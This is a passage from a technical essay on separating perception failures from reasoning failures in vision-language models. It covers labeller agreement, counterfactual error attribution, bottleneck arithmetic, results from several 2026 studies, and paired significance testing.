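Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers, perception and reasoning errors were about equally common. In a later study, *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu and colleagues attributed 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on three sets of visual mathematics problems to perception errors. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for these errors in the model's working. The two studies differ in their models, problems and labelling methods. A labeller that looks only for perception errors may find one in a solution that would have failed anyway because of bad reasoning.

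### People and models as labellers

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so most large studies use a model to label failures. But a model that can't see a detail will treat a misreading of it as correct and look for the error in the reasoning that follows. GPT-5.4's checks of pictures, discussed earlier, have this weakness in seeing details.

Agreement with people is a reasonable check, but the percentage needs some care. GPT-5.4's agreement with Qian and colleagues on 92% of 50 errors in MM-CreativityBench means 46 cases, so the true rate could be as low as 81%. Two labellers will also agree often by chance if one label is much more common than the rest. Suppose that each of them assigns 87% of errors to perception and 13% to reasoning, at random. They will agree in 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

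κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 92% observed agreement, κ would be (0.92 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent but much less impressive than 92%.

The categories in MM-CreativityBench, which include imagined features, unsuitable shapes or materials, and safety risks, don't separate failures of perception from failures of reasoning. A model that chooses a part made of the wrong material may have misidentified the material, or identified it correctly and misjudged what it could do. GPT-5.4 couldn't have distinguished these cases, because it received the model's final answer but neither its reasoning nor a picture of the chosen part. The high agreement therefore doesn't show how often perception failed.

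Wu and colleagues label failures more convincingly when they select questions for training perception. They keep a question only if the model answers it wrongly from the picture and correctly from a caption. This classifies each failure by what corrects it, so nobody has to interpret the model's working. The same test could check labels assigned by reading that working. If a labeller attributes 100 errors to perception, the evaluator can state the misread fact in text for each one and count how many answers become correct.

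### Whether the working produced the answer

All labelling of written reasoning assumes that the reasoning led to the answer. The training data for MM-CreativityBench show how easily a model can write convincing reasoning for a conclusion it was given. Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the intended answer and the order in which to inspect the parts, and told it to write as if it were working the problem out normally. For some of the mistaken responses, they told it to invent details and steer away from the best answer while sounding just as natural. A reader of the text alone might take either kind of response for a sincere attempt to solve the problem.

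A correct solution can also contain claims whose source is unclear. In the sink task, the trained 4B model correctly chose the comb and described its plastic as durable and springy. The comb's written description names such properties but doesn't give their values. The model may have judged them from the picture, or it may have assumed that the comb was durable and springy because the description named those properties. A labeller who checks only whether the claims are plausible would find no error.

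An evaluator who can edit a model's written reasoning can test directly whether the answer depends on it. Suppose a model writes that the noodle is in two pieces and then chooses the tongs. The evaluator changes "two pieces" to "one piece", leaves the picture unchanged and has the model continue from the edited sentence. If it now chooses the noodle, its answer depends on that sentence. If it still chooses the tongs, it may have selected them before writing the sentence, or it may have relied on the picture instead of the edit. Repeating the test without the picture would help separate these explanations.

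## Calculating which ability limits the score

A developer can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much a model's score would rise if the model saw perfectly or reasoned perfectly. Tracing individual errors doesn't show this. The estimate depends on how often perception and reasoning failures occur in the same task.

### Seeing times reasoning

Suppose a model answers correctly only if it reads the scene correctly and then reasons correctly. Let *p* be the probability that it reads the scene correctly (the first section called this *s*), and *r* the probability that it reasons correctly once it has the right facts. If the two are independent, so that tasks with difficult pictures are no harder to reason about than others, then

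accuracy = *p* × *r*

With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, 100 tasks divide like this:

| | Reasoning would succeed | Reasoning would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the scene correctly | 40 | 40 |
| Misreads the scene | 10 | 10 |

The model scores 40%. If it read every image correctly, it would also solve the 10 tasks it fails only because of a misreading, and would score 50%. If its reasoning were perfect instead, it would solve 40 additional tasks and score 80%. Solving the other 10 tasks would require fixing both.

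Those 10 points make it hard to say how much of the loss each ability causes. A developer who fixes seeing first and then reasoning will credit seeing with 10 points and reasoning with 50. In the opposite order, reasoning gets 40 and seeing gets 20. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing the errors of object detectors, warns that fixing errors in sequence favours whichever type is fixed last. It recommends measuring every fix from the same starting point. Here, that gives 10 points for seeing and 40 for reasoning, with the shared 10 reported separately.

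Another shortcut is to count every perception failure as a success. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for an agent that steers a camera in response to written requests, and average accuracy rises from 66.2% to 82.0%. In the example above, this method would count all 20 misread tasks as successes and give 60%, although perfect perception would give only 50%. The 82.0% is therefore best read as an upper limit on accuracy with perfect perception.

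### Guessing, and tasks that are hard twice

Suppose each task has four options, and the model guesses at random whenever it misreads the scene or reasons badly. It scores 40 + 60/4 = 55%. Perfect seeing would add 7.5 points and perfect reasoning would add 30. Both gains are a quarter smaller than they were without guessing, so their ratio stays the same. A standard correction for guessing recovers the original score, since (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40.

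Lucky answers distort the result more when they follow only one kind of failure. The fuller formula in the first section, *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *g*, covers this case. Here *g* is the share of misread tasks that the model still answers correctly. With *g* = 0.25, the score is 45% and perfect seeing would add only 5 points. With *g* = 0.5, it would add nothing, because the model does as well after a misreading as after a correct reading.

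Kanade and Ganu found that models can misperceive an image and still answer correctly. On the *VRIQ* puzzles, describing every picture correctly would raise GPT-4o's score by 6 points but Claude Opus 5's by only 0.2, assuming each model still solved the same share of the puzzles it describes correctly.

Independence is also doubtful. A cluttered scene with many tools is harder to read, and it gives the model more to reason about. If *b* is the share of tasks in which both abilities fail, then, leaving guessing aside,

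accuracy = *p* + *r* − 1 + *b*

With *p* and *r* still at 0.8 and 0.5, the overlap alone can move the score by 20 points:

| Both fail (*b*) | Accuracy | Gain from perfect seeing | Gain from perfect reasoning | Gain only from fixing both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 10% (independent) | 40% | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 30 | 20 |

In the last row the model misreads a fifth of the scenes, yet perfect seeing would not raise its score at all.

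One can also model the difficulty of each task directly. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) adapts a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. It splits a model's ability into a base level and three additions, for having the image, having the text and combining the two:

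ability = base + image + text + cross-modal

Each added term counts only when the model receives the corresponding input, and a question's difficulty is split the same way. This handles uneven tasks better than a single *p* and *r*. But the image term measures how much a model benefits from having the picture, which includes both reading it and reasoning about it.

Multiplying *p* by *r* also assumes that a model that can do each part separately can do them together. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by giving the same model three tasks for each problem: extract the facts from the picture, solve the problem from the correct facts, and answer directly from the picture. If the model fails only at the third task, the error is a composition failure, which the formula does not account for.

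A task that the model can neither extract nor solve counts as an extraction failure under this scheme. The 100 tasks above would then include 20 extraction failures and 40 solving failures, even though perfect extraction would let the model solve only 10 more.

### Measuring both abilities against one description

An evaluator needs values for *p* and *r* to use any of these formulas. In their May 2026 study of asymmetric training, Wu and colleagues get these values by using a complete written description of the picture as a reference. They test the Sudoku grids from the first section and graph colouring, in which the model has to colour points with as few colours as possible so that points joined by a line always have different colours. For graph colouring, the description lists which points are joined.

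The model writes a description and then reasons from it, and three measures follow:

- End-to-end accuracy is the share of puzzles for which the final answer is correct.
- Perception accuracy is the share for which the model's description matches the reference exactly.
- Reasoning accuracy is the share that the model solves when the reference replaces its own description and it reasons afresh. It can still see the picture.

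Wu and colleagues reject measuring reasoning ability by whether the model's reasoning is correct for the puzzle as the model described it, because some misreadings make a puzzle easier. For example, a model that overlooks half the lines in a graph has fewer restrictions to satisfy.

After ordinary reinforcement learning on graph colouring, Qwen3-VL-2B had an end-to-end accuracy of 18.8%, a perception accuracy of 22.6% and a reasoning accuracy of 31.0%. If perception and reasoning were independent, it should have solved only 0.226 × 0.310 = 7% of the puzzles. The graphs have seven to nine points, and those with few lines are easy both to read and to colour, which is probably the main reason for the difference. A model can also overlook a line and still produce a valid colouring.

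If we ignore such lucky colourings, the overlap formula gives *b* = 0.188 + 1 − 0.226 − 0.310 = 65%. Perfect perception would raise the score by about 12 points and perfect reasoning by about 4. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that perception is the main limit, but nearly two-thirds of the puzzles would still need both abilities to improve.

Exact matching works only where there is one agreed description. For a scene like the pool, it would reject an accurate description worded differently from the reference. For realistic tasks, Wu and colleagues therefore gave a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the image, question and description, and used it to judge whether the description was accurate and sufficient for that question. Perception accuracy then depends on the question as well as the image, and on how accurately the larger model interprets the image.

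Several cheaper substitutes were compared with exact matching on the puzzles. CLIP similarity, the basis of CLIPScore, was almost useless, with correlations between −0.001 and 0.08. Having the model solve the puzzle four times from its own description gave correlations of 0.66 to 0.71. Comparing the description with one written by Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.72 to 0.96.

For tool-use tasks, a checklist might be better than any of these. The evaluator would list the facts that decide the answer, such as that the noodle is in two pieces and how long the tongs are, and accept any description that conveys them all. This would be stricter than judging by a general impression of quality, and it wouldn't penalise a model for leaving out the colour of the tiles.

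### Replacing one ability at a time

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) replaces each ability in turn. In its synthetic task, a model is taught a new concept from one positive example and a few negative ones, and must then decide which of eight further images fit the concept. Suppose the positive example is a camel with feathers and no markings, and the negative examples are a horse and a pig, also with feathers and no markings. The concept must then be the camel's shape, provided that a single attribute defines it.

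Every image is a combination of a shape, a texture and a pattern, so the correct attributes are known. A program can also work out the concept from them perfectly. That makes it possible to combine the model's own readings or the true attributes with the model's own reasoning or a perfect solver. Here are the results for four of the 16 open models:

| Model | Own readings, own reasoning | True attributes, own reasoning | Own readings, perfect solver |
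| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.719 | 0.849 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.541 | 0.553 | 0.721 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.681 | 0.959 | 0.718 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.517 | 0.675 | 0.667 |

Each score is the average of the accuracy on images that fit the concept and the accuracy on images that don't, so guessing gives 0.5. The perfect solver always scores 1 when given the true attributes.

Ogata and colleagues' main analysis replaces perception first. It splits a model's total loss into four parts:

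1 − image score = rule gap + reasoning gap + perception gap + format gap

The rule gap is the score the model loses even when given the rule and the true attributes. The reasoning gap is what it loses by having to infer the rule from the true attributes, and the perception gap is the further loss when its own readings replace those attributes. The format gap is the difference in score between working from those readings and working directly from the images. For Gemma 4 31B, the rule gap is 0, the reasoning gap is 0.151, the perception gap is 0.129 and the format gap is 0.049, for a total of 0.329, so reasoning looks like a larger problem than perception.

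In the opposite order, perfect reasoning first adds 0.074 to the score of 0.719, and true attributes then add the remaining 0.207. For this model, whichever ability is repaired second looks like the bigger limit, because its gain includes the episodes that needed both repairs.

The order matters even more for a model that reasons badly. Gemma 4 12B gains only 0.012 when given the true attributes, although it identifies textures correctly just 70% of the time. It reasons too poorly to make much use of correct facts, so its misreadings appear to have almost no effect on its score.

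Ogata and colleagues therefore also corrected one ability at a time, always starting from the model's own readings and reasoning. The result matched the main one for 13 of the 16 models. Reasoning is the larger limit for all the Qwen3-VL models and most of the Gemma 4 models, and perception is the larger limit for the larger InternVL3.5 models. For Gemma 4 31B, the larger limit changed from reasoning to perception, since the model reaches 0.849 with true attributes and 0.793 with perfect reasoning. The larger limit also changed for InternVL3.5-2B and 4B, but the 2B model's difference of 0.008 may well be chance.

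"Perfect reasoning" is hard to define when the model misreads the facts, because its readings often contradict each other or leave several rules possible. Gemma 4 31B's readings led to a single rule in only 65% of episodes. The score of 0.793 comes from a solver that guesses when the remaining rules disagree. If those episodes count as wrong, the score falls to 0.562, and perfect reasoning seems to make the model worse. In the pool problem, a model might misread every tool as too short, and logic alone wouldn't determine what a perfect reasoner should do next.

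The result also depends on how strictly perception is measured. Gemma 4 31B read every attribute of every relevant image correctly for only about 12% of the queries, yet it scored 0.733 on those, compared with 0.671 overall, so most of its misreadings evidently did little harm. A model's score when given the true attributes as text is also not an upper limit on its score from images, for the reasons given in the section on text restatements. Gemma 4 12B scored 0.610 from the images and 0.553 from the true attributes.

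### Whether training the weaker ability helps more

If a diagnosis is right, it should predict what improves the model. Yang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that end in the right answer. Their diagnosis, described earlier, yields three ratios:

- perceptual headroom = failures corrected by better descriptions / all failures
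- reasoning headroom = failures corrected by a stronger reasoner / all failures
- reasoning index = failures corrected by a stronger reasoner / failures corrected by either

The two groups of corrected failures overlap considerably. On MMMU, better descriptions corrected 41% of Qwen3-VL-2B's failures and a stronger reasoner corrected 64%, but together they corrected only about 73%. Either repair alone was therefore enough for roughly 32% of the failures. The simple *p* × *r* model doesn't allow this overlap, because better reasoning can't fix a task that fails only through misreading. Some of these corrections may come only from having an extra chance to answer, and giving the model another attempt without help would show how many.

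Here are Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-2B, in order of the reasoning index. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, with MME converted to a 100-point scale:

| Benchmark | Perceptual headroom | Reasoning index | Change from ordinary reinforcement learning | Further change with attention training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PerceptionBench | 0.43 | 0.41 | −1.4 | +3.1 |
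| VisNumBench | 0.54 | 0.58 | +0.2 | +5.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.66 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| MATH-Vision | 0.22 | 0.79 | +4.6 | +3.0 |
| ScienceQA | 0.73 | 0.85 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| MMMU | 0.41 | 0.87 | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| MME | 0.55 | 0.94 | +6.2 | +2.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores least on the two benchmarks where reasoning explained the smallest share of the correctable failures. Yang and colleagues report the same general trend for two training algorithms and two model sizes, with smaller gains where perceptual headroom was larger and larger gains where the reasoning index was higher. This is useful independent support for the diagnosis, which didn't use the training scores.

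There is less support for using the diagnosis to choose a training method. Yang and colleagues tried one method that rewards good descriptions and another that concentrates training on the words most dependent on the image. Strengthening either method did not consistently shift the gains towards benchmarks with more perceptual headroom. A third method trains the model's attention to parts of the image directly. As it was strengthened, those benchmarks stopped gaining less than the others, but they didn't start gaining more. The smaller model's average score was also slightly lower with this method than with ordinary reinforcement learning (46.1 against 46.5).

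The last column of the table shows results for GRAD, the paper's own method. GRAD trains the model to distribute its attention over the image in its worse attempts at a problem as it did in its most successful one. The average rose to 49.4, and the largest further gains were on the two benchmarks with the lowest reasoning index. One would hope for this pattern, but the larger Qwen3-VL-4B doesn't show it. Its largest further gain, 3.9 points, was on MME, where its reasoning index was highest. The further gain didn't increase with perceptual headroom for either model, but a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected with seven benchmarks, one random seed and headroom estimated from 200 questions per benchmark.

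Wu and colleagues have stronger evidence, though only from small models and mostly from puzzles. When their models learned from worked solutions, the image description made up just over 2% of the text, so training did little to improve perception. Shifting weight from the reasoning to the description, with the best choice of weight, raised end-to-end accuracy by 10.0 to 13.8 points in all four combinations of model and puzzle.

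Wu and colleagues added a reward for correct descriptions during reinforcement learning. The best setting raised scores by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of the four combinations and lowered them by 1.6 points in the fourth. They say this reward is needed because a correct final answer correlates more strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00) than with correct perception (0.34 to 0.43). Too much weight on perception weakened reasoning, so even correctly identifying the weaker ability doesn't justify training only that ability.

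### Whether a gap could be chance

All these calculations subtract one score from another, and small differences may be noise. Suppose a model gets the same 100 tasks as text and as pictures, and solves 60 from text and 50 from pictures. It solves 40 in both versions, 20 only from text, 10 only from the picture and 30 in neither.

The exact McNemar test is made for such pairs. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses it to compare language models on Yiddish, gives the reasoning. Tasks with the same result in both versions reveal nothing about which version is easier, so the test ignores them. That leaves 30 tasks. If the versions were equally hard, each of these would be as likely to favour text as the picture, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, is

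2 × P(at least 20 heads in 30 tosses) ≈ 0.10

A 10-point gap like this one would therefore turn up about one time in ten even if pictures made no difference, which is more often than the usual threshold of one in twenty. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation scores, would give almost the same probability, 0.10, although it replaces the exact test with an approximation when there are 25 or more differing tasks.

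The two totals aren't enough to calculate this. All three of these sets of results have 60% for text and 50% for pictures:

| Solved only from text | Solved only from the picture | Solved in both | Solved in neither | McNemar *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2 | 48 | 38 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 0.31 |

Evaluators therefore need to use the same tasks in both versions and publish the result for each one. If the text tasks and picture tasks were different, one set might simply be easier. Pairing removes that uncertainty, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows with the formula

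variance of the gap = (variance of text scores + variance of image scores − 2 × covariance) / number of tasks

The covariance is positive when the same tasks tend to be hard in both versions, and a larger covariance makes smaller gaps detectable.

Repeated runs reduce a different source of noise. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% typically have to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing and by 8 with it. Averaging over many runs as well reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

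More runs can't make up for too few tasks, though. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Nor can an evaluator count every run as a new task. Five identical runs of the pool example would give 100 tasks solved only from text and 50 solved only from the picture, and McNemar's test would return a *p* below 0.0001 although nothing new had been learned. The right procedure is to average the runs for each task, subtract the image average from the text average, and calculate the standard error from those differences:

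standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of tasks)

For a single run of the example, this is about 5.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 21.

Several images of the same task require the same care. They are worth having, because one unclear drawing of the noodle then matters less. But four pictures of one pool problem share its goal, its tools and its solution, so their results tend to agree. If *m* is the number of pictures per task and ρ is the correlation between their results, the variance is larger than for independent tasks by a factor of

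1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With four pictures of each task and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the variance of the average score is 2.5 times what it would be if the results were independent. The 400 pictures of 100 tasks therefore give about as much information as 160 independent tasks. In Miller's data from DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, ignoring this grouping made the standard error a third of its correct size.

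Testing many models also raises the risk of a false alarm. If 16 models had no real modality gap and an evaluator tested each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 56%, assuming independent results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) addresses this by fitting a single statistical model to all the scores, which accounts for shared questions and groups of questions, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

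To decide which ability limits a model more, the evaluator has to compare the two repaired scores directly. Even if true attributes bring a significant gain and perfect reasoning doesn't, the two gains may be nearly the same size. For Gemma 4 31B, the test would compare the two scores, 0.849 and 0.793, episode by episode, and group episodes built from the same positive example.
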